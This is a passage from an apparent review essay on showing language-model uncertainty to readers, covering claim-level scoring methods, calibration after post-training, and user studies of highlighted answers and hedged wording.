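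Token entropy gives each claim its own score, but it was still close to chance at telling true claims from false ones. This weakens the case for the simplest displays, which colour words by the probabilities the model has already computed.

AUROC also combines comparisons between claims in the same answer with comparisons across answers, but a reader deciding what to check in an answer needs only the former. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues report that when they paired a high-uncertainty claim with a low-uncertainty one from the same answer, the probe gave the high-uncertainty claim the higher uncertainty score in 94% of pairs. It still made some large mistakes. In an answer about the University of Alabama, the probe gave the claim that Kennedy sent federal troops an uncertainty of only 0.09, although 71% of the extra answers that took a position contradicted it.

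### What a reader would see in 100 claims

To test how the scores relate to truth, five people who had not worked on the project each fact-checked 400 claims from Qwen3-14B. They had to cite an outside source for every judgement. Only one person judged each claim, so we don't know how often two people would have agreed.

They found that 18.6% of the claims were wrong. Suppose a display colours the 20 least certain claims out of every 100 red and leaves the other 80 plain. The error rates that Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues measured among the most certain 80% of claims give the following numbers.

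| Method | Wrong claims in red | True claims in red | Wrong claims left plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect ranking | 18.6 | 1.4 | 0 |
| SPANUQ probe | 10.2 | 9.8 | 8.4 |
| Token entropy | 6.4 | 13.6 | 12.2 |
| Agreement among samples | 5.7 | 14.3 | 12.9 |
| Stated percentage | 5.5 | 14.5 | 13.1 |
| Probability of "True" | 5.2 | 14.8 | 13.4 |
| Chance | 3.7 | 16.3 | 14.9 |

With the probe, about half of the red claims and about one in ten of the plain claims are wrong. The ranking is far from perfect, but a reader who checks the red claims finds almost three times as many errors as one who checks 20 claims at random. A reader who uses the stated percentage instead finds fewer than two more errors than random checking would find.

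Agreement among samples predicted the labels far better than token entropy did, but it caught slightly fewer real errors than token entropy. The labels come from repeated samples, which gives an advantage to methods that also use repeated samples.

Claims in the probe's second and third groups of 20 are much less likely to be wrong than those in the first. About 18% of the second group are wrong, which is no higher than the overall error rate, and about 11% of the third. Among the 40 claims with the lowest uncertainty, 6.3% are wrong. A single shade of red would therefore give readers most of the probe's information about this model's claims.

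Whether checking only the red claims saves time depends on how much time a missed error wastes. If a check takes 2 minutes and always catches an error, and a missed error wastes 10 minutes, checking the 20 red claims takes a total of 124 minutes per 100 claims, compared with 186 for checking nothing and 200 for checking everything. If a missed error wastes 20 minutes, checking only the red claims takes 208 minutes, slightly more than checking everything. The best option is then to check the 60 lowest-scoring claims, which takes about 170 minutes. These savings are modest, and if the model made fewer errors, a larger share of the red claims would be true.

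### Errors the model repeats every time

Labels based on agreement among a model's sampled answers cannot detect a false claim that the model repeats in every sample, because none of the answers contradicts it.

The human checks show how common this was. As the labels rise, so does the share of wrong claims.

| Label (share of contradictions) | Claims | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,562 | 5.8% |
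| 0.2 to 0.4 | 122 | 36.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 66 | 47.0% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 81 | 72.8% |
| 0.8 and above | 169 | 87.6% |

The labels are clearly related to whether claims are true. But the first row contains most of the claims (1,562), and its 5.8% error rate amounts to about 91 errors, roughly a quarter of the 373 or so in the whole sample. About 147 errors, or 39%, had labels below 0.5, so a display with a single cut-off at 0.5 would leave them all unmarked, even if it used the labels themselves.

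Lowering the cut-off catches more errors, but not all of them. Colouring every claim with a label of at least 0.2 would mark 22 claims in 100 and catch about 14 of the 18.6 errors, noticeably more than the probe catches when it marks 20 claims. Repeated sampling would therefore reveal some of the errors the probe misses, but it requires generating 20 extra answers and judging every claim against each of them. The other 4 or 5 errors would remain among the claims that the model nearly always repeats. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues suggest cut-offs of about 0.3 for medical or legal work, 0.5 for customer service and 0.7 for creative writing, all of which would leave the most consistent errors uncoloured.

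Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues suggest that a model's activations may contain signs of doubt that don't appear in its text, which could let their probe find errors that its labels miss. This is possible, but their training makes it less likely, because every repeated falsehood in the training data trains the probe to rate a false claim as certain. Labels from web searches, such as those Obeso and colleagues used for their probes, don't have this problem, although search results have errors of their own.

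The opposite mistake, giving a true claim high uncertainty, usually reflects real inconsistency in the model's answers. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues examined 45 such claims and found that the extra answers contradicted one another in 40 of them. Better software for splitting and comparing claims would therefore remove few of these false alarms.

Confident errors also occur in newer models. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same trivia questions and asked each question three more times. Of the 99 questions the researchers kept, DeepSeek Flash got nine wrong and repeated four of those errors in all three extra answers. Sonnet 5 got eight wrong and repeated two. More than three extra samples might have exposed some of these errors by producing different answers, but the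 pattern matches the larger study.

Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues warn that readers may assume unhighlighted text has been checked. They consider this danger greatest for confident errors, because these have the lowest uncertainty. They want interfaces to tell users that low uncertainty doesn't guarantee correctness. This notice is accurate but applies equally to every unhighlighted claim, so it can't help a reader find the 8 wrong ones among 80.

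### What post-training does to confidence

Developers first train a model to predict text, which produces a base model, and then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. This second stage, called post-training, makes models more useful but tends to make them overconfident. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 is a well-known early source for this. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites that report and the work by Tian and colleagues as evidence that post-training harms calibration.

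The comparison was repeated on six newer open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The average calibration error of the answer probabilities was 0.06 for the base models and 0.19 after post-training. It rose to 0.22 when the questions came in the chat format that people normally use. The increase varied widely between models. With post-training and the chat format combined, the error rose from 0.06 to 0.11 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and from 0.06 to 0.42 for the smallest Gemma.

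#### Calibration of meanings

Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem that one fact can be worded many ways, because each answer is a single letter. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) studied open questions in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the confidence is 0.7. For a calibrated model, the largest group would be right on 70% of the questions where the confidence is 0.7.

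Researchers ran over 650 evaluations on models of up to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of trivia or factual questions and two sets of maths problems. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters. Larger models answered more questions correctly, but they were no better calibrated.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by the way base models learn. Training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose that on some questions the model gives its favourite answer 70%, adding up all its wordings, but is right only 60% of the time. The part of the average penalty that depends on this split is

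−0.6 × ln 0.7 − 0.4 × ln 0.3 = 0.696.

If the model lowered the probability of its top answer to 60% and scaled up everything else, the loss would fall to 0.673. Training should find such an easy improvement. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no improvement of this kind remains. They conjecture that training finds all of them, and support this with partial proofs and experiments.

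The adjustment is easy only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer. Reasoning step by step can therefore make calibration worse, because a model can't determine the solution to a hard maths problem until it has worked through it. When base models reasoned in writing on maths problems, they became underconfident, because the most common final answer was usually right even when many of the sampled answers differed from it.

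Post-training that rewards preferred answers does not reward a model for keeping its probabilities accurate. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version trained to imitate example answers were fairly well calibrated, but a version further trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers was significantly miscalibrated. Many of the other post-trained models were overconfident too.

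In a display based on repeated answers, this kind of overconfidence causes more errors to be shown with high confidence. If a post-trained model gives the same answer 95% of the time on a set of questions but is right on only 80% of them, it repeats a wrong answer almost every time on one question in five. A developer can rescale the score from 0.95 to 0.80 to match the average accuracy, but the rescaled score still doesn't distinguish the wrong answers from the right ones.

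#### Confidence in the model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that post-trained models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own. They placed identical answers in either the model's part of the conversation or the user's, and asked the model how likely each was to be right. Average confidence was higher for the model's own answers by 16 points when measured by the probability of "True", by 18 when the model stated a percentage, and by 27 when it used phrases such as "somewhat high".

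Software that colours claims could present each claim to the model as coming from the user. In tests, this reduced calibration error considerably, by 0.18 on average for stated percentages. But the tests asked about all four options for each question, three of which were always wrong, so anything that lowered confidence in every option would have reduced the error. A chat assistant gets most of its claims right, and it isn't clear that presenting them as the user's would better separate the true ones from the false ones.

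### Whether hedging words track confidence

Models also express confidence in ordinary language, with phrases such as "I think" and "it is likely that". If a model used each phrase at a consistent level of confidence, software could convert the phrases into colours with almost no extra work, even if those levels differed from what people mean by the same phrases.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They told the models to use at most one hedging phrase per sentence when uncertain. They measured a model's confidence in each sentence as the share of the model's other answers that didn't contradict that sentence, and averaged these scores for each hedging phrase.

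Each phrase's average confidence was fairly close to the confidence measured in new sentences when the questions came from the same set, with a difference of 0.11 for GPT-5. On a different set of questions the difference grew to 0.26, so "probably" may express a different level of confidence in a trivia answer than in a science answer. The averages also varied little between phrases, with a standard deviation of 16% of the mean for GPT-5 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the mean were 0.8, the standard deviations would be 0.13 and 0.06, so there would be little variation for several color shades to show.

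Most models ranked the phrases in much the same order across question sets, but largely because Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases. When they removed it, the rank correlation between sets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though one small Qwen model was unaffected. In most of these models, then, whether a sentence contains a hedge is more informative than which hedge it contains. The larger models' choice of hedge may provide some finer information, because their phrases formed several clusters of confidence, but the clusters were close together.

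These results measure the model's self-agreement, not how often the hedged sentences were false. They suggest that a display covering many subjects could use hedging words to assign at most two colours. Asking the model to give its confidence as a number seems more promising, at least with recent models.

### Tests on recent models

Meyer and colleagues asked DeepSeek Flash for five claims about each of 20 people, with a confidence for each claim. These per-claim confidences are closer to what a coloured display needs than the single percentage in the *SPANUQ* comparison. Claude Sonnet 5 then checked the claims against Wikipedia. After the researchers corrected its judgements, 83 claims were supported, five were contradicted and 12 couldn't be decided.

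The AUROC was 0.884, much higher than the 0.593 for Qwen3-14B's stated percentages. The model, task and labels all differ, so the difference can't be attributed to asking about each claim. The 0.884 is also based on only five errors, and changing the score of one could move it by up to 0.2. The average confidence was 0.92 for supported claims and 0.83 for contradicted ones, so most of the errors would look green on a fixed scale from red to green. A display would need to stretch the top of the scale to make the difference visible.

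Grading errors are a serious problem in tests like this. Sonnet 5, the grader, marked 20 claims as contradicted, but the researchers found that 15 of these marks were wrong. Strong models make so few errors that a grader's mistakes can outnumber them. When a grader marks a true claim as false, justified high confidence in that claim looks like overconfidence. The researchers rechecked only the claims marked as contradicted, so they would have missed any false claim that Sonnet 5 accepted.

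On the trivia questions, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Sonnet 5. Agreement with three extra answers had an AUROC of only 0.765 and 0.790, partly because it allows just four possible scores, too few for a fine ranking. But when Meyer and colleagues reworded the request for confidence without changing its meaning, between 4% and 9% of the stated scores for the same answers crossed 0.8. If 0.8 were the boundary between green and amber, those answers would change colour because of the wording alone.

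#### Differences between tasks

Good calibration on one task may not carry over to another task or another model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol was well calibrated on two tasks with images. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that its stated confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy at telling AI-made faces from photographs. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) found that it stated 97.9% confidence on average in a quiz about charts and was right 97.1% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 97.8% confidence on the same quiz but was right only 84.3% of the time. Sánchez also gave six models, including these two, harder questions about a folder of financial documents. When the folder contained irrelevant files, the models were right between 67.5% and 80.5% of the time, and Sánchez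 reports that they stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong.

The finance test had only 41 questions, each asked three times, and Sánchez found that some of its conclusions depended on how strictly the software graded the answers. If the result holds, colours based on these models' stated confidence would do little to help readers find the models' errors in such documents.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, compared 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. The questions covered spatial puzzles, arithmetic, exact words from famous books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Guessing at random and always stating 25% would earn a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better, at 0.103, but five of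 the 15 models did worse than this guesser. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, although it was newer than several models that beat it. Cheaper models like this one are often the ones that answer everyday questions, so a company can't assume that tests of its best model apply to the rest.

These tests give each answer a single score. We found no comparison of per-claim scores across subjects such as medicine, law and history for any of the leading commercial models. *SPANUQ* uses prompts on many topics, but its main results pool them. Its breakdown of biographies by the person's fame offers limited reassurance, with an AUROC of 0.953 for the best-known people and 0.937 for the most obscure.

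#### Reasoning models

It isn't clear whether reasoning at length before answering makes a model's confidence more reliable. In *ConfidenceBench*, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but high effort made no clear further difference, with a score of 0.121. The Brier score also improves when a model gets more answers right, so the gain may not come from better judgement of its own answers. On logic proofs, only GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 had fairly low calibration errors, of 0.12 to 0.13, according to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026).

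Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, scored individual claims from DeepSeek-R1, an older reasoning model. When they extracted claims from its reasoning as well as its answer, the intermediate claims had poorly calibrated scores that obscured the score for the conclusion. They recommend scoring only the final answer. This makes sense for a display, since a model may consider a wrong date in its reasoning and then reject it.

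On trivia questions, Abbasli and colleagues' method gave GPT-4o a calibration error of just 0.006, but the AUROC was 0.623 for GPT-4o and 0.618 for DeepSeek-R1. Colours based on these scores would be right on average but would do little to help a reader find the errors. Abbasli and colleagues also report that their method fails on questions built around common misconceptions. That is plausible, because a model that has absorbed a misconception will probably repeat it with confidence. However, nearly all the answers in that part of the test seem to have received the same grade, which makes its figures hard to interpret.

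## Experiments in which parts of an answer were highlighted

Several research teams have tested how people respond to answers with the doubtful parts highlighted, and the results conflict. In one experiment, colours doubled the share of people who picked the right car. In another, they made people agree more with a medical chatbot, whether or not it was right.

### Highlights that fell on the errors

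*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest success. Participants imagined running a delivery service and tried to choose whichever of two cars had the higher ratio of cargo space to length. In a first experiment with 90 people, some used an ordinary search engine and others a search tool built on GPT-3.5. The language model cut the time per decision from 3.4 minutes to 1.6, and on most pairs of cars its users chose about as well as those with the search engine. But one pair included a Toyota 4Runner, for which the model tended to give the cargo space with the back seats up instead of folded down. On that pair, only 47% of its users chose correctly, compared with 93% of those with the search engine, yet both groups rated their tools as equally reliable.

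The second experiment tested colours on 120 people, who all used a similar tool built on GPT-3. One group saw measurements highlighted in red if the model had given them a token probability of 50% or less, and in green otherwise. A second group saw only the red highlighting, and a third saw plain text. On the pair that the model tended to get wrong, 26% of people chose correctly with plain text, 58% with red and green, and 53% with red alone. On the two easy pairs, accuracy was high in all three groups.

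The colours worked by prompting people to ask again. The table shows how many people asked a meaningful follow-up question after putting the whole comparison into their first query.

| | Easy pair, tool mostly right | Hard pair, tool often wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 2 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Either colour scheme | 5 of 24 | 15 of 31 |

The conditions were unusually favourable to highlighting. To control what people saw, Spatharioti and colleagues gave the model the true measurements in advance for every query except the first about the hard pair. Most errors therefore appeared in red, and anyone who asked again got the right figures. In ordinary use, asking the same model again may well produce the same mistake. The experiment also wasn't designed to test wrong figures in green, so it can't show how much harm they do. More than 40% of the people who saw colours still chose the wrong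 car, although one more query would probably have corrected them.

Spatharioti and colleagues took the idea from an earlier experiment on computer code. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, 2023) gave 30 programmers three short Python tasks, with up to ten minutes for each. Codex, an early OpenAI model, had written a solution with errors for each task. Each programmer got one solution in plain text, one with highlights on tokens that Codex had given a low probability, and one with highlights on tokens that programmers were most likely to change.

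To find those tokens, the researchers had asked nine other programmers to correct the same solutions. Six of them worked on each solution, and the display highlighted any token that at least four of the six had edited. The two methods highlighted almost the same amount of code, 205 characters for token probability and 203 for likely edits.

| | No highlights | Low token probability | Likely edits |
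|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (minutes, limit 10) | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Automatic tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Usefulness of the highlights (1 to 7) | | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Programmers finished sooner when likely edits were highlighted than when token probabilities were (p = .003). The advantage over plain code was less certain (p = .066), and the differences in tests passed could be due to chance (p = .145). The time limit probably made the measured benefit smaller, because 70% of programmers ran out of time with plain code or token probabilities, compared with 44% with likely edits.

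One task shows why the two kinds of highlight differed so much. The program was supposed to convert a number to base 7, and its only error was an extra "0" at the end of every result. The highlights based on edits marked only that "0". The highlights based on token probability marked words such as "class", "if" and "return", which were all correct. A code model gives a token a low probability wherever it could reasonably have continued in several ways, such as when it names a variable or begins a loop, so a programmer who inspects these places finds nothing to fix. One participant said of the token-probability highlights that "it was noise, so I completely ignored it".

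The editing records support this explanation. Programmers changed 65% of the tokens that the edit-based display highlighted, but only 47% of the same tokens without highlights. They changed 26% of low-probability tokens with highlights and 23% without. Highlights apparently affected programmers' edits only when the highlighted code looked worth changing.

The edit-based highlights were close to an answer key because they came from people who had already corrected the same code. They show what accurate highlights could achieve, but a developer would need another way to produce them for new code. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training a model on the edits that coding tools record. Even good highlights may encourage people to stop too soon. Deleting the extra "0" made the base 7 program pass every test, but it still failed in a rare case. Three of nine programmers missed this case with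 edit-based highlights, about as many as the two of eleven who missed it without them. Those who missed it with the highlights submitted sooner, after 6.8 minutes instead of 7.5, but these numbers are too small to show whether the highlights made them stop early.

### Highlights spread through an argument

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested highlights on advice that people had to judge without looking anything up. Their 400 participants answered two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered each question alone, read advice from GPT-4o, and then answered again, with a small bonus for being right. The researchers had prepared both good and bad advice and gave each participant a random mixture. One group saw words highlighted in pink if their token probability was below about 0.61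 and in a stronger red if it was below about 0.37.

On the logic questions, highlights reduced overreliance. People whose first answer differed from the advice accepted wrong advice 56% of the time with plain text and 38% of the time with highlights (p = .01). But they also accepted right advice less often with highlights, 52% of the time instead of 66%. This 14-point drop could be due to chance (p = .1), though it is nearly as large as the 18-point drop for wrong advice.

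The jar task gives firmer evidence that highlights can put people off good advice. When the advice was good, people moved their estimate nearly all the way to the suggested number 47% of the time with plain text and 30% of the time with highlights (p = .02). Highlights made no clear difference under looser definitions of accepting advice, which also count people who moved only part of the way. The highlights may have made people reluctant to adopt the number in full without making them ignore it.

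Final accuracy on the logic questions did not differ significantly between the groups. This is not very surprising, because rejecting right advice after giving a different answer always leaves a person wrong, while rejecting wrong advice leaves them right only if their first answer was right, as 36% of first answers were. A display that causes equal numbers of both kinds of rejection will therefore tend to lower accuracy on questions this hard.

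A third group saw no highlights, but every piece of advice ended with the same reminder to verify the information. On the logic questions, this group accepted correct advice 71% of the time and wrong advice 44% of the time, a better combination than with either plain text or highlights. Because the reminder never varied, people couldn't have used it to tell which advice to doubt, but it may have made them think harder about all of it. The reminder had no such benefit on the jars, and Bo and colleagues expect its effect to fade with repetition.

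People also rated the highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than plain advice. In the experiments by Do and colleagues, by contrast, IBM employees trusted a system more when it coloured its errors, but they had the correct text beside the answer. Readers can't easily tell what is supposed to be wrong with a pink word in a logical argument.

#### Medical questions with a search panel

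In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Nearly all of the participants had a university degree, and none had a medical job. GPT-4o mini had answered four of the questions correctly and four incorrectly. Participants could check its answers by opening the links in them or using a Google search panel next to them before giving their own answer.

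Four groups of 48 participants read the same answers. The first group saw plain text. The second saw every word shaded red, darker for words with lower token probability, with a slider for hiding the paler marks. The third saw a diagram that divided the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with a percentage from the model. The last group saw a bar with one percentage for the whole answer. In the table, an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from plain text.

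| | Plain text | Words | Reasoning steps | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 73.0%* | 66.9% | 65.7% |
| Answered correctly | 65.7% | 64.8% | 64.6% | 61.7% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.16 | 3.96* | 4.09* |

No display made people significantly more or less accurate. Each group gave only 384 answers, so the experiment could have missed a real gain of about five points, but it gives no reason to expect one. The evidence for the increase in agreement with shaded words is also fairly weak, because the researchers compared around ten outcomes across three displays and reported this result only as p ≤ .05.

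People checked answers less when they saw the diagram of reasoning steps. They clicked a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for plain text, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. Villavicencio and colleagues think people used the diagram as a substitute for outside evidence. One participant saw no need to verify the answer because the AI tool had summarised "all key information".

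A more favourable interpretation is that the diagram may have helped people skip searches they didn't need. People with the diagram searched on 33.9% of the questions the AI got wrong and 15.7% of those it got right, while the plain-text group's search rates didn't differ significantly between the two. The diagram group was also about as accurate as the plain-text group, with fewer searches. But they were no faster, so reading the diagram probably took up any time they saved on searching.

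#### Was granularity the cause?

Villavicencio and colleagues attribute these differences to granularity, but the displays also differed in graphics and scoring. The shaded words used token probabilities, while the other two displays used percentages stated by the model, which the researchers adjusted for the reasoning steps. The diagram also labelled each argument as supporting or attacking the central claim, which could affect checking even without scores.

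The researchers argue that, in practice, each unit of text needs its own scoring method and graphics, and that using the same ones for all three would have meant testing unrealistic displays and putting some of them at a disadvantage. They kept the wording of the answers identical and compared the displays side by side to remove obvious conflicts, such as a low score for an answer whose steps all had high scores.

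This is a good defence of comparing three realistic products, but it doesn't justify advice about granularity in general. The constraint is also looser than they suggest, because they note that developers can show token probabilities for individual words or combine them for each reasoning step or the whole answer. All three could appear in the same shades of red. Without such a test, we know that people checked less with this particular diagram, but not whether they would check less if an ordinary answer had its claims coloured.

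#### More agreement, but no better judgement

A useful display should increase the difference between how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. The table shows these rates for both experiments, with the difference in the last column. A larger difference means that people were better at telling right advice from wrong. The rates for the logic questions include only people whose first answer differed from the advice, so the two experiments shouldn't be compared directly.

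| Task | Display | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Plain text | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 |
| | Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 |
| | Reasoning steps | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 |
| | Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 |
| Logic questions | Plain text | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| | Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 14 |
| | Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 27 |

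Marking words by token probability made people more willing to accept medical advice and less willing to accept advice on logic. In both cases, acceptance of correct and incorrect advice changed by similar amounts, so the marks did little to help people tell them apart. We would expect this if the marks contained almost no information about which answers were wrong.

It isn't clear why acceptance rose in one experiment and fell in the other. The people with logic questions had already committed to an answer, and the highlights may have given them a reason to keep it. The people with medical questions had no answer of their own, and seeing mostly pale words may have reassured them.

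Accepting more of an AI's answers can help or hurt, depending on how often the AI is right. Half of the medical answers were wrong, so the gains and losses from accepting more of them cancelled out. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, those who saw shaded words would have answered about 84% of the questions correctly, compared with 79% for those who saw plain text, but they would still have caught fewer of the AI's errors.

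### Studies of where people spend their checks

Two newer studies measured more directly whether people find errors in long texts. In the U-Lens study by Mei and colleagues, 18 people each prepared two long answers for a teammate, using U-Lens for one and the simpler sentence labels for the other. They were allowed only five checks per answer. A check could be opening a Wikipedia page on the topic or asking a language model.

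With U-Lens, people used an average of 0.13 of their five checks on text without errors, compared with 1.75 with sentence labels. They finished in 22 minutes instead of 29. Their judgements after checking were correct 72.5% of the time with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, but this difference could be due to chance. If people judged true and false statements equally well, they would have caught about 3.5 errors per answer with U-Lens and 2.0 with the labels.

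Both displays scored claims with largely the same software, which Mei and colleagues had trained on answers that another model had graded using web searches. The difference therefore probably comes mostly from how the displays presented the scores. The study doesn't show that U-Lens is better than plain text, because no participants used plain text. The answers came from Qwen3-8B, a small model, and the researchers left out answers with hardly any errors, so people checking a better model's answers would probably waste more of their checks.

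When not in a hurry, one participant searched the unmarked text for anything the software had missed, which uses up some of the time the highlights save.

*CARE* (2026) tested software that flags problems in AI-written medical summaries, including important information that a summary leaves out. Three clinicians, who were also co-authors, reviewed summaries with and without the flags. With the flags, the share of known omissions identified during a review rose from 50.4% to 79.0%. But this figure counts an omission as identified if the software flagged it, even if the clinician missed it. The clinicians' own detection rate rose by 9.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. A high detection rate for the software and clinician together is therefore poor evidence that the clinician will correct the summary.

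### Why the results disagree

The table compares the experiments that had a plain-text group. It leaves out the displays by Villavicencio and colleagues that didn't mark words in the text.

| Experiment | What the colours marked | How people could check | Result compared with plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatharioti and colleagues | Figures with low token probability, arranged to include most errors | Ask the tool again and get true figures | Correct choices rose from 26% to 53% or 58% |
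| Vasconcelos and colleagues, likely edits | Code that other programmers had changed | Run the code and its tests | Probably faster, accuracy uncertain |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues, token probability | Code with low token probability | Run the code and its tests | No benefit |
| Bo and colleagues | Words with low token probability | Think again | Less acceptance of wrong advice, and probably of right advice |
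| Villavicencio and colleagues | Words shaded by token probability | Search the web or open links | More agreement, no gain in accuracy |

#### Whether the colours marked errors

The quality of the scores is the best-supported explanation, because Vasconcelos and colleagues tested it almost in isolation. They kept the programmers, tasks, highlighting style and amount of highlighted code the same for both methods, and only the highlights that fell on errors helped.

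This doesn't necessarily contradict Spatharioti and colleagues, whose colours also came from token probabilities, because they used the probability of a single number. There are few other ways to write a cargo space of 47 cubic feet, so a low probability for "47" mostly means that the model was considering other numbers, whereas a word in the middle of an argument usually has many alternatives that would mean much the same. They also set up the car task so that the errors would have low probabilities.

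The advice that Bo and colleagues used was especially hard to score in this way because they deliberately generated arguments for wrong options. Once a model is arguing for option B, the probability of each word depends mostly on how naturally the argument reads, and may reveal little about whether B is correct.

#### One figure or a long argument

The car buyers needed four measurements, and one wrong figure could reverse their choice. When that figure was marked in red, they knew exactly what to ask next. But a medical answer contained several statements, and a reader who found a mistake in one still had to work out whether the answer should be yes or no.

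Length alone doesn't explain the results, however, because people in the U-Lens study directed nearly all their checks at real errors even though the answers were long. It may matter more whether each mark identifies something specific enough to check. Readers can check a birthplace in a long biography or the extra "0" in a program, but not a doubtful word such as "therefore" in a short argument.

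This is encouraging for displays that colour claims. Bo et al. and Villavicencio et al. marked single words, so their results are weaker evidence against colouring whole claims than they first appear.

#### Whether checking gave the right answer

People can act on a warning and still get the wrong answer. In the medical experiment, people who saw the diagram of reasoning steps searched about twice as often when the AI was wrong, but were no more accurate than people who saw plain text. Villavicencio and colleagues mention a participant who reported checking carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half the questions right. In the checking rule described earlier, d is the chance that a check finds an existing error, and here it was low.

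In the car experiment, d was close to 1 and a check took one query. The programmers could run the tests as often as they liked, and the readers in the U-Lens study could open the relevant Wikipedia page. Bo and colleagues did not allow outside checks, so their participants could respond to a highlight only by trusting the advice less. We can therefore learn little from that experiment about the main purpose of confidence colouring, which is to help people decide what to look up.

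Easy checking isn't enough either, because the programmers had the same tests with both kinds of highlight and only one kind helped them. In the successful experiments, the highlights were accurate and users had a way to check that usually worked. No experiment varied both, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

#### How much text the display marked

The amount of marking explains little of the disagreement, although some people in the medical experiment called the shaded words "visual noise". Vasconcelos and colleagues highlighted equal amounts of code with both methods and got different results. In the car experiment, colouring every figure worked about as well as colouring only the doubtful ones, though there were few figures to colour.

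Spatharioti and colleagues found in pilot tests that schemes with more than two colours were less effective. Extra colours helped the students in the simulated chemical plant, but those students had training that the car buyers, like most chatbot users, lacked.

#### What realistic scores might do

None of these experiments tested whether people catch more errors in a long answer when every claim is coloured using realistic scores than when the text is plain. Combining the car experiment with the tests of scoring methods gives a rough estimate. In the car experiment, colours raised the share of correct choices by about 30 percentage points when most errors were red. When Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues marked the least certain fifth of claims, the marked claims included about 55% of the errors with their probe and about 34% with token entropy. If people responded to red in the same way and treated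 the unmarked errors as they would in plain text, the gain would fall to about 16 points with the probe and 10 with token entropy.

Both figures are probably too high for everyday use. They hold only if checking a red claim nearly always gives the right answer, which was true of the car figures but not of the medical questions. They also hold only if people keep responding to red. The car buyers made only three decisions and saw few false alarms, whereas about half of the claims the probe would colour red are true.

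## Experiments with hedged wording, whole-answer scores, omission and sources

Developers can warn readers about doubtful claims without colouring them. They can have the model hedge its wording, put one score on the whole answer, remove or blur the doubtful claims, or show evidence and let readers decide. All of these cause less clutter than colours, and some have done well in experiments.

### Hedged wording

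Most people already know how to respond to a friend who begins an answer with "I'm not sure, but", so hedges, unlike colors, need no legend. They also work in spoken answers and for people who can't tell red from green. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) add in *I'm Not Sure, But* that people often prefer words to numbers for expressing uncertainty, and that even experts misread the numbers.

The researchers tested hedges on 404 Americans, who each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could search the web. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers, with links, from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had adapted these answers from replies Microsoft's Copilot gave in July 2023, and four of the eight were wrong. One of these three groups saw every answer without hedges. For the second, a random half of the answers opened with a first-person hedge like "I'm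 not sure, but it seems like" instead of "Yes" or "No". The third saw impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

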